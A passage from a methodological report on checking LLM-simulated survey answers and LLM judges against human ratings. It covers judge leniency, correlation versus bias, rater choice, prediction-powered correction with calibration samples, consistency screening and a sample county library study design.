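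That holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Suppose 40 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates mention opening hours, but q0 is 0.25 for graduates' longer answers and 0.45 for non-graduates' answers. The judge would then report 83 percent for graduates and 71 percent for non-graduates, a 12-point difference that does not exist in the answers. A researcher therefore has to check both error rates separately for each group being compared.

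### Evidence of leniency

The error rates in the example are close to those in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96 percent of the valid comments but typically under 25 percent of the invalid ones, such as those that suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't there.

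The effect on the average score was small because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid. When the true share of valid comments is 0.925, the formula gives a reported share of 0.944, which is about two percentage points too high. The same judge would overstate a true share of 0.40 by 43 points. Simulated survey answers are likely to have a lower valid share than these comments, and so a larger overstatement. Even the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues matched people's closed answers only about 70 percent of the time.

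Rare errors also make a lenient judge look accurate. A judge with these error rates would be right about 91 percent of the comments, but a program that accepted every comment would be right about 92.5 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge in the study. It rejected the most invalid comments (53.5 percent) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8 percent). The largest error by any judge was an underestimate. One judge estimated that 75.2 percent of a model's comments were valid, compared with 92.8 percent according to experts. The highest estimate for that model was 97.6 percent.

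Combining the judges by majority vote did not help identify invalid comments. It caught only 19.2 percent of them, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most judges make. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting any comment that at least four of the 14 judges considered invalid, but this rule still caught only 30.9 percent.

A second example concerns simulated people, though not their survey answers. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to carry out tasks on the websites of British banks and fashion retailers. A language model then recommended improvements based on records of these visits. GPT-5.4 judged whether each recommendation would be useful, and three experts did the same for 43 of them. The judge accepted 43 percent of the recommendations that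 the experts had rejected, which corresponds to a q0 of 0.57.

Chowdhury and colleagues then added an instruction to "BE VERY HARSH" and to reject any recommendation that three human raters would not all accept. Agreement with the experts' majority verdict rose from κ = 0.40 to 0.48. In a sample of 43, about two recommendations could account for a change of this size. Chowdhury and colleagues did not report the new rate of wrongly accepted recommendations, so it is unclear how much the instruction reduced the leniency.

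Replacing the judge had a much larger effect on the headline result. With GPT-5.4 and the harsh instruction, 44.7 percent of the main system's recommendations counted as useful, compared with 63.9 percent of the same recommendations with the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also agreed more closely with the experts (κ = 0.59), so the harsh instruction may have made the older judge too strict. Both judges ranked the main system above a text-only simulation, and the text-only simulation above a method that used no simulated visits.

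In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) found that whether LLM judges scored higher or lower than people depended on the measure. People and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations with automated voice agents. The table gives the human score divided by the judge's score, so a value below 1 means the judge was more generous. Each range covers both judges, two industries and three set-ups.

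| Measure | Human score / judge's score |
|---|---|
| Reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.12–0.66 |
| User experience | 0.44–0.56 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.76–0.97 |
| Two safety measures | 1.06–6.08 |

The human scores in these ratios come from one of three annotators, and the choice of annotator matters for the first row. In one retail set-up, the chosen annotator gave goal achievement 0.197, and the ratios imply that the judges gave it about 0.44 and 0.30. But another annotator gave it 0.652, which would make both judges look too strict. The finding on user experience is more secure because all three annotators scored it at about 0.2 in the set-up that gave the agent no information about the customer, while both judges scored it above 0.4.

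### Evidence against a general gap

Other studies found that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem fairly close to validating a digital twin. Models read earlier messages from a social media user, a chat group member or a character in a novel, then wrote a reply as that person. GPT-5 compared each imitation with the original reply and scored it from 1 to 5 for opinion, logic and style. In a separate test, it chose which of four candidate replies fitted the person best.

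Three experts repeated both tasks on 50 items each. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at ρ = 0.591, and the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.605. For the choice among four replies, κ was 0.646 between the judge and the experts and 0.673 among the experts. Because the samples are small, the interval around 0.591 is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.75 by the rough method described earlier, so the judge could be clearly worse than a human rater or somewhat better.

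The LLM judge gave even the best model's imitations an average of only 2.13 out of 5 across the three types of person. An LLM judge can therefore give fluent text low scores when instructed to compare it with a real reply. Du and colleagues did not report the experts' average, however, so it is unclear whether the judge's scores were low enough to match the experts'.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, found that an LLM judge can agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. Five annotators and the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated 54 real and simulated meetings and debates on two ten-point scales. The correlation between the judge and the annotators was 0.546 for how consistent the speakers were and 0.586 for how well they worked together, compared with 0.521 and 0.441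 among the annotators. This is possible because one person's ratings contain a lot of random error, so a judge that makes fewer random errors can match a panel's shared view more closely than a single member does.

Human raters gave higher scores than the automated evaluation in one study. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took real online maths lessons and had models write the student's next message. The automated evaluation checked whether the simulated message matched the real one in type, correctness and any error it contained. A small trained model classified the message type, and GPT-5 mini judged correctness and errors. Three people with experience of teaching maths made the same checks on a smaller sample.

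| Simulation | Same type of message (people / automated) | Same correctness (people / automated) | Same error (people / automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 79% / 68% | 64% / 58% | 6% / 5% |
| Simple prompt | 61% / 50% | 61% / 59% | 4% / 2% |
| Prompt with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 65% / 51% | 71% / 68% | 24% / 19% |

All nine human scores are higher than the automated ones, probably because, according to Scarlatos and colleagues, people rated only messages from later in each lesson, which are easier to predict. The difference therefore does not show that the automated evaluation was too harsh. The agreement figures are more informative because they come from the same messages. Between people and the automated evaluation, κ was 0.73 for message type, 0.69 for correctness and 0.61 for errors. Between two people, it was 0.50, 0.72 and 0.62.

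The rankings in the table also differ on correctness, where the automated evaluation put the simple prompt slightly ahead of the fine-tuned model and the human raters put it slightly behind. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the raters more often labelled the simple prompt's messages as neither right nor wrong, possibly because the messages were long-winded. That label counted as a mismatch whenever the real student's message was right or wrong.

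Clear instructions may explain some of the better results. In both *TwinVoice* and the tutoring study, the judge had to compare the generated text with the real person's reply. The judges of programming feedback had to work out for themselves whether a comment was correct. Judging a simulated survey answer is easier when the researcher has the person's real answer than when the person was never asked the question.

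### Why a high ρ can hide an inflated average

Many of the favourable results are correlations, which can't show whether the judge is more lenient than human raters. If the judge added a point to every score, the correlation (ρ) would stay the same. In this invented example, a human rater and a judge score six simulated answers for how well they match the real ones.

| Answer | Human rater | LLM judge |
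|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 5 |
| **Average** | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| **Share scoring 3 or more** | 33% | 67% |

ρ is exactly 1, but the judge's average is a full point too high. If the researcher counts every answer with at least 3 points as acceptable, the judge doubles the simulation's success rate. A Pearson correlation would also be 1. The share of answers on which the two scores are identical would reveal the problem, since here it is zero, but it would not show whether the judge was too generous or too strict.

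The same thing happens in real data. Besides collecting ten-point ratings, Kamoi and colleagues had the annotators and the judge mark every turn that showed certain kinds of awkward behaviour in 36 conversations. They correlated the number of marked turns per conversation. The human counts below are averages over the five annotators, out of 1,080 turns.

| Behaviour | ρ, judge and people | ρ among people | Turns marked by people | Turns marked by judge |
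|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 0.67 | 0.21 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Evasive answer | 0.66 | 0.36 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Repetition | 0.61 | 0.37 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Interruption | 0.67 | 0.73 | 33.4 | 12 |

All four correlations between the judge and the human annotators are above 0.6, but the judge found more than four times as many turns with unclear intent as the annotators did, and only about a third as many interruptions. A researcher could therefore use this judge to find which conversations contain the most evasive answers, but not to estimate how common evasive answers are.

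A validation has to report both the correlation between the judge's and the human scores and their average difference on the same texts. For yes-or-no verdicts, it should give the share of good answers the judge accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects (q0). Estimating q0 needs particular care because a random sample may contain very few bad answers. If 7 of 100 answers are bad and the judge rejects 2 of them, the estimate of q0 is 0.29, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.08 to 0.64.

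An automated judge whose scores correlate with human ratings may be good enough for choosing the better of two simulations, but only if it is equally lenient towards both. A judge that gives polished writing higher scores would favour the model that writes best, which may not be the one that matches people most closely.

### Plausible answers and correct ones

In all these comparisons, human ratings are the standard. Their value as a standard depends on what the raters know and what the researcher asks them. A rater who sees only a simulated answer can judge whether it is believable, but usually not whether it matches the real respondent's view.

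*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated interviewees built to test interviewing software. Three raters experienced in qualitative research read 100 excerpts, half from real interviews and half from simulated ones, and rated how realistic the interviewee was on a four-point scale. The simulated interviewees averaged 3.51 and the real ones 3.34. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and the reported test implies a 95 percent interval for it of about −0.1 to 0.5 points. The simulated interviewees could therefore be anywhere from slightly less realistic to noticeably more realistic than real people.

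These ratings are a suitable test for Ivey and colleagues, because their simulated interviewees do not represent particular people and only have to behave enough like interviewees to show how good the interviewing software is. The same ratings would not show whether a simulated survey has the right opinions in the right proportions, because 30 completely realistic interviewees could all hold views that are rare in the population.

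People sometimes find an LLM's imitation of a speaker more convincing than the speaker's real answers. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to imitate 112 guests of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Each prompt contained an audience question and the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article. In June 2024, a sample of 948 British adults rated real and imitated answers without knowing that a model had written some of them.

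The imitations scored higher on authenticity, relevance and coherence. When participants saw one answer at a time, the effect size was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the imitation was rated higher in every pair whose ratings differed. When they saw both answers side by side, the effect size for authenticity fell to 0.28.

These participants rated real answers as less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed them to randomly chosen public figures. The participants therefore had some idea of what each guest might say, and the imitations matched those expectations.

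Participants nevertheless rated about half of the pairs as dissimilar in meaning and about a third as similar. Across pairs, similarity in content had almost no relationship with authenticity (ρ = −0.16). Herbold and colleagues then examined 50 of the dissimilar pairs. In 13, the imitation took a different position from the guest's, and in another 14, the model answered a question that the guest had avoided. If these 50 are typical of the dissimilar pairs, about 13 percent of all the imitations took a different position from the guest's.

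The comparison puts the guests at a disadvantage because they were speaking live on television, often with reasons to dodge the question, while the model could write 200 tidy words on the topic. Survey respondents are at a similar disadvantage, since many write a few hurried words in a text box. A rater who rewards relevance and coherence would therefore tend to prefer the simulated answer, even though those qualities make it unlike the real one.

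Raters can do better if they know something about the person, but perhaps not by much. In *TwinVoice*, three experts read a social media user's earlier posts and tried to pick that user's real reply from four options. They were right 64 percent of the time on average, and 66 percent when they voted. GPT-5 was right 60 percent of the time on the same 50 items. These scores are all far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but the experts still chose someone else's reply about a third of the time.

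It is safest to show the rater the real answer and ask a narrow question, such as whether the simulated answer takes the same side. The rater then doesn't have to guess what the person would have said. Ratings will still contain some error. Among the *Question Time* participants, agreement between two people judging the same item was modest on every measure, including similarity of content, with Cronbach's alpha at most 0.55.

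### Strangers, experts and the person being simulated

The person being simulated knows things that no outside rater does. *SPeCtrum* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 80 people to judge simulations of themselves. The researchers had collected three kinds of information about each person: 19 demographic facts, questionnaire results on personality and values, and short essays about likes, dislikes and daily routines. Each participant compared four simulations, one based on each kind of information and one on all three, and rated how well they matched the participant's view of themselves.

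The participants preferred the simulation based on the full profile. Among the other three, the one based on essays did best. In an earlier automated evaluation, however, the essays alone did about as well as the full profile. That evaluation used 45 characters from American television series such as *Friends*. It tested whether models could identify a character from the profile and whether GPT-4o, playing the character, accepted statements the simulation had made about itself.

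The two evaluations differ in subjects as well as raters, so the gap between their results does not necessarily mean that the automated evaluation missed something people notice in simulations of themselves. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about famous television characters, so an essay about a character's routines may be enough for a model to infer the rest, which it cannot do for an unknown participant. Separating the two explanations would require the participants themselves, strangers and an LLM judge to rate the same simulations.

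Self-ratings also have weaknesses. People may prefer a flattering portrait to an accurate one, and they may recognize themselves in a simulation that answers differently than they would. A person's answer recorded before the simulation existed is therefore a better reference than their opinion of the simulated answer. Their opinion is most useful where no recorded answer exists, for example when the simulation gives reasons that the survey didn't collect.

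The choice between expert and ordinary raters can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B, then rated the same summaries.

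| Comparison | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.03–0.07 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.01–0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61–0.63 |

This judge looks moderately good when compared only with the experts, and useless when compared only with the crowdworkers. A better judge would not resolve the conflict. As model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' ratings did not predict the crowdworkers' ratings either.

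The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so their ratings were not random, but they seem to have rated something different from what the experts rated. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which news article was being summarized. High agreement within a panel therefore shows that its members share a standard, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

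Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The two panels had the same written instructions but worked differently. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round, which may have brought their views closer together. This effect can be strong. In the website study by Chowdhury and colleagues, agreement among three experts rose from κ = 0.38 when they worked alone to 0.72 after they debated their verdicts. The judge's final κ of 0.48 is above the experts' initial agreement but well below their agreement after debate.

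Raters of simulated survey answers could diverge in the same way. Crowdworkers might give high marks to any answer about an interesting question, while survey experts look for differences between the simulations. A simple check is to calculate how much of the variation in the ratings is between questions and how much is between simulations. If almost none is between simulations, either the simulations are equally good or the panel's ratings cannot distinguish them. The random-pairing control would help separate these explanations, because a panel that rates how well answers match the person should give lower marks to answers paired with the wrong person.

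## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

A researcher can measure a simulation's error on a few hundred real people, called the calibration sample, and subtract that error from the results for thousands of simulated people. The model must answer as each real person, so that every real answer has a simulated counterpart. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for automated predictions of any kind.

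### Subtracting the error from a group difference

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question for 5,000 personas, half of them graduates. The simulated graduates agree more often than the non-graduates by 30 percentage points. The researcher then surveys 400 other people, 200 from each group, and simulates their answers too. Among these 400, the simulated gap is 29 points and the real gap is 12, so the simulation overstates the gap by 17 points. Subtracting this error from the result for the 5,000 gives the corrected gap:

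30 − (29 − 12) = 13 points

The error of 17 points is itself an estimate with its own sampling error. For the average answer in one group, the variance of the corrected result is:

Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

Here n is the number of real people in the group and N is the number of additional simulated ones. The variance of a gap is the sum of this expression for the two groups. Adding simulated answers shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny with 2,500 per group. The first term depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the same people's real answers.

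Assume also that 56 percent of real graduates and 44 percent of real non-graduates agree, and that real and simulated answers correlate at 0.28 within each group. That was Gemini's average correlation in the test with 14,000 matched Europeans.

| Estimate | Gap in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 30 | 27 to 33 |
| Real answers alone | 12 | 2 to 22 |
| Full correction | 13 | 1 to 25 |
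| Correction with the best weight | 12.3 | 3 to 22 |

The simulation alone gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. Full correction removes the bias, but its interval is wider than the one from the real answers alone, because subtracting a weakly related answer adds more noise than it removes. A later version of the method, PPI++, limits this damage with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected result = real result + λ × (simulated result for the 5,000 − simulated result for the 400)

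With λ = 1, the estimate is 12 + (30 − 29) = 13, as before. With λ = 0, it uses only the real answers. Here, λ = 0.29 minimizes the variance. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows that full correction (λ = 1) is less precise than using the real answers alone whenever the best λ is below 0.5.

### What the calibration sample has to look like

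The calibration sample must be a random sample of the target population. If the 400 people came from a library's mailing list, their answers would show the simulation's error for library users, which may differ from its error for everyone else. A researcher can sample some groups more heavily, but only if they know each person's probability of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

The 5,000 personas must describe the same population and contain the same kinds of information as the personas of the 400 human respondents, which makes very detailed personas hard to use. Two-hour interviews improved predictions in the study by Park and colleagues, but few researchers have interviews with thousands of people who have not yet been asked the new question. Panel companies can build detailed personas more easily because they store years of answers from their members.

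Each group also needs enough people. If only 30 of the 400 were graduates, the margin of error from the real answers alone would grow from about 10 to 18 points, and simulated answers this weak could hardly reduce it.

Finally, the model must not have learned from the calibration answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 74 of the 1,466 participants in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims, then tried to correct its results with the same 74. The model's average rating of the false claims was 1.57 on a four-point accuracy scale, compared with 2.04 among real people, and the correction raised it only to 1.58. A model that has memorized the calibration answers seems to make no errors on them, so the correction has no error to subtract.

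### How little weak predictions add

With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between people's real and simulated answers. The corrected estimate is then as precise as an uncorrected one from a sample 1 / (1 − r²) times as large. At a correlation of 0.28, that factor is about 1.085, so the 400 people would give at most the precision of 434. Matching the precision of 800 people would take a correlation of 0.71.

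Actual gains have been about this small. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on GPT-4o's answers to 68 questions from Twin-2K-500 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 133 questions from a 2024 US election survey. The best weight for the simulated answers was zero on 26 questions in the first survey and 40 in the second, so they didn't help on those questions. Correction lowered the average squared error by only 3.6 percent in the first survey and 1.5 percent in the second.

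They gained more by changing how many people answered each question. Their rule assigns respondents in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, divided by the cost of an answer. This variance is unknown before the survey, so they trained a model to predict it from the wording of earlier questions. Together with correction, this allocation reduced squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent compared with an even split and no simulation.

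A simulation can be accurate without being useful for this purpose. If a model gives everyone the correct average, its error is small, but its answers contain no information about how respondents differ, so the best weight for them is zero. A model that rates everything exactly one point too high is less accurate, but correction removes its error completely.

The survey about COVID-19 claims shows how much a corrected result can depend on the human sample. Choi and colleagues also corrected four simulations that used prompts without fine-tuning. For false claims, the least accurate simulation improved from 1.77 to 2.12, while one that was almost right got slightly worse, from 2.02 to 2.11. All four ended at 2.11 or 2.12, presumably close to the average of the 74 people in the calibration sample.

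### Fine-tuning or correction

Real answers can also improve the simulation through fine-tuning, but answers used for fine-tuning are then unavailable for correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared the two uses on three questions. One came from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in a day, and the target was their average energy intake. The other two were Pew questions about living standards (691 people) and the Supreme Court (643 people).

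The experiments tested two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods on three small open models and GPT-4o mini, and used a calibration sample of 100 people. The ranges below cover the results for the four methods, each averaged over the three questions.

| Correction | Error in the average answer | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35–86% | not applicable |
| Full | 7–19% | −43% to −32% |
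| With the best weight | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The correction reduced error from as much as 86 percent to 5 percent or less, but most of the corrected estimate came from the 100 people. The best weights for the simulated answers averaged only 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 on the three questions, and a plain average of the human answers would have had no systematic error either. The change in effective sample size is a better measure of what the models added. The largest gain was 14 percent, for energy intake with personas based on earlier answers.

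Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 real answers from the food survey between fine-tuning and correction in five different ways. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Precision was highest with the reverse split, but the error was larger and the results were much less certain. They recommend using most answers for correction. If the aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions, they suggest using all the answers for fine-tuning, because correction adjusts only the estimate, not the simulated answers. The best split may differ on other surveys.

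Correcting the overall average can also make the estimates for some groups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted a fine-tuned model's answers to match the corrected average, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Shifting everyone's answers by the same amount also leaves the gap between two groups unchanged, so a researcher who wants to measure that gap has to correct it directly, as in the example with graduates.

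### Correcting an LLM judge's scores

The acceptance formula in the previous section corrects the share of answers that a judge calls good. PPI can also correct average scores and comparisons between groups. The researcher has people score a random subset of the texts, compares their scores with the judge's, and subtracts the difference from the judge's result.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts nine common statistical tests for this purpose and illustrates the method with an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A student tests whether new style instructions improve the feedback on 60 interviews. An LLM judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the instructions seem not to help. The student then rates 15 texts from each version by hand. After correction, the new version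 scores 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo's data are artificial, with a built-in true improvement of 1.5 points and a judge that rewards length. The new instructions make the feedback shorter, so the judge's bias almost cancels the improvement. The correction reversed the verdict in about 63 percent of 60 random repetitions. A standard agreement check would not have revealed the problem, because the judge and the student agreed closely (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

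A second example uses 860 real essays by students learning English. Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave each essay. In a sample of 30 essays on each of four topics, the judges agreed with trained raters at κ = 0.66, which many researchers would accept. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After correction with the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

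High agreement is therefore no reason to skip the correction. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated texts per group, and never fewer than 15. Arawjo also recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge and the human raters, at which point each human rating is worth about 1.5 ratings. Below 0.2, the judge is hardly worth using. Simulated respondents with a correlation of 0.28 have a squared correlation of only 0.08. Judges can do better because they read the same text as the human rater, whereas a simulated respondent has to guess an answer from a persona. The human ratings also have to be good, because the correction treats them as the truth.

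### Resemblance or correction

Researchers disagree about whether simulated answers need correction. Some treat similar results from simulated and real people in one study as grounds for using simulated people alone in related studies. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for exploration but cannot support a confirmatory claim, such as that an effect exists in the population.

One reason is that a model may recall the first study from its training data, an advantage it would not have on a new one. Another is that even small errors can distort a group difference if they vary between the groups. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced a regression estimate biased by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

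Simulated results can also seem closer to human results than they are if researchers count only the human effects that the models reproduced. In 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people.

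The best argument for relying on resemblance rather than correction is that correction requires real people. Supporters of resemblance hope to study populations that no survey can reach, including people in the past, and nobody can draw a calibration sample from those populations. Simulation is more tempting in these cases, but the results are no easier to check.

Hullman and colleagues themselves also raise a practical objection to correction. Once researchers have surveyed enough people to measure the bias reliably, they may have enough data to answer the question without a model. Hullman and colleagues describe the gains so far as modest, even though one of them, Broska, helped develop a correction method for such studies.

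Researchers can justify using a simulation to choose which questions or experiments to try on people if its results resemble human results. To justify a claim about an average, gap or regression coefficient in a population, they can correct the simulated estimate of that quantity with a calibration sample of people from that population. The correction does not make individual simulated answers accurate or measure the error on other questions. Its confidence intervals are approximate in small samples, and any single estimate can still be wrong by chance.

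### Screening before a large survey

A cheaper check can rule out some simulations before anyone pays for a survey. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If simulated women rate a claim's harmfulness at 4 out of 6 and simulated men rate it at 2, the simulated average person's rating should be between 2 and 4. An average of 5 would be impossible for a population of men and women. A stricter version requires the same proportions of men and women to explain the average for every claim on a topic.

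The study tested six models on four divisive topics with four prompts each. Only 12 of the 96 combinations met the standard of placing the average between men and women for at least 80 percent of claims, and 19 passed the stricter test.

Neumann and colleagues also checked simulated gender gaps against common sense. Men and women should agree that the claim "A circle is round" is harmless but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Seven showed a significant gender gap on obvious claims like the first, and the other two showed no significant gap on abortion. Fine-tuning a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims fixed this problem but made its averages less consistent.

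All three faulty cycle-lane simulations from the beginning of this report would pass the consistency test, because their overall support of 50 percent lies between the support in the youngest and oldest groups. A failure matters less when every persona has its own traits, because the model then never has to answer as an "average person". A pass cannot justify publishing a simulated result. Neumann and colleagues treat a pass as a reason to continue testing, and several failures as a reason to consider dropping the simulation.

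### A plan for one study

Suppose a county wants to know how views on its libraries vary with age and education, and whether simulated residents could help. It can afford to survey 1,000 randomly chosen adults. The numbers below describe one reasonable design.

| Part of the study | Size |
|---|---|
| People for choosing the model, prompts and judge instructions | 200 |
| People in the calibration sample | 800 |
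| Additional personas from the same population | 5,000 |
| Pairs of real and simulated texts for the judge | 800 |
| Pairs that people also rate | 200, plus 50 mismatched pairs |

Before seeing the 800 people's answers, the researcher registers four correlations: age and education, each with support for higher library spending and with support for replacing staff with self-service machines. The researcher also registers how answers will be coded, the model version and the prompts. With 800 people, each ρ computed from their answers has a margin of error of about 0.07. A true correlation of 0.12 would be statistically significant about 80 percent of the time, even after adjusting for the four tests.

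The researcher also decides in advance what counts as success. One possible rule requires the 90 percent interval for the difference between the real and simulated ρ to lie between −0.15 and 0.15. A simulation with exactly the right correlation would pass at least 80 percent of the time. The simulation counts as reversing an association if the two correlations have opposite signs and both 95 percent intervals exclude zero.

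To correct ρ, the researcher calculates it for the 800 real answers, their 800 simulated counterparts and the 5,000 additional personas, then combines the three values with the weighted formula above. The interval comes from the paired bootstrap described earlier, which here also redraws the additional personas.

Each of the 800 people also explains one answer in a sentence or two, and the model writes an explanation for each person. An LLM judge decides whether the two texts give the same main reason. Two people independently rate 200 of these pairs without seeing the judge's verdict, 100 from the younger half of the sample and 100 from the older half. As a control, they also rate 50 randomly mismatched pairs, mixed in without labels. With the 200 ratings alone, the margin of error for the share of matching reasons would be about 7 points. Adding a judge whose verdicts have a squared correlation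 of 0.4 with the human ratings would reduce it to about 6. The margin for the gap between younger and older people would fall from about 14 points to about 12.

The report should give the simulated, real and corrected results side by side, with their intervals, for all four correlations and for the matching reasons. It should also give the weights, the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, the error from guessing zero for every correlation, and the number of undefined correlations. For the judge, it should include the exact version and instructions, the agreement between the two human raters, the shares of good and bad pairs the judge accepted, and the results for the mismatched pairs.

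The county should also check whether the simulation adds enough precision to justify setting aside 200 people. If real and simulated answers correlate at 0.28, combining the 5,000 personas with the 800 people estimates an average about as precisely as surveying 858 people. Surveying all 1,000 people without the model would be more precise. In this design, the correlation must exceed about 0.48 for the simulation to make up for the 200 people, unless the county plans to use the same model and prompts again in later surveys.
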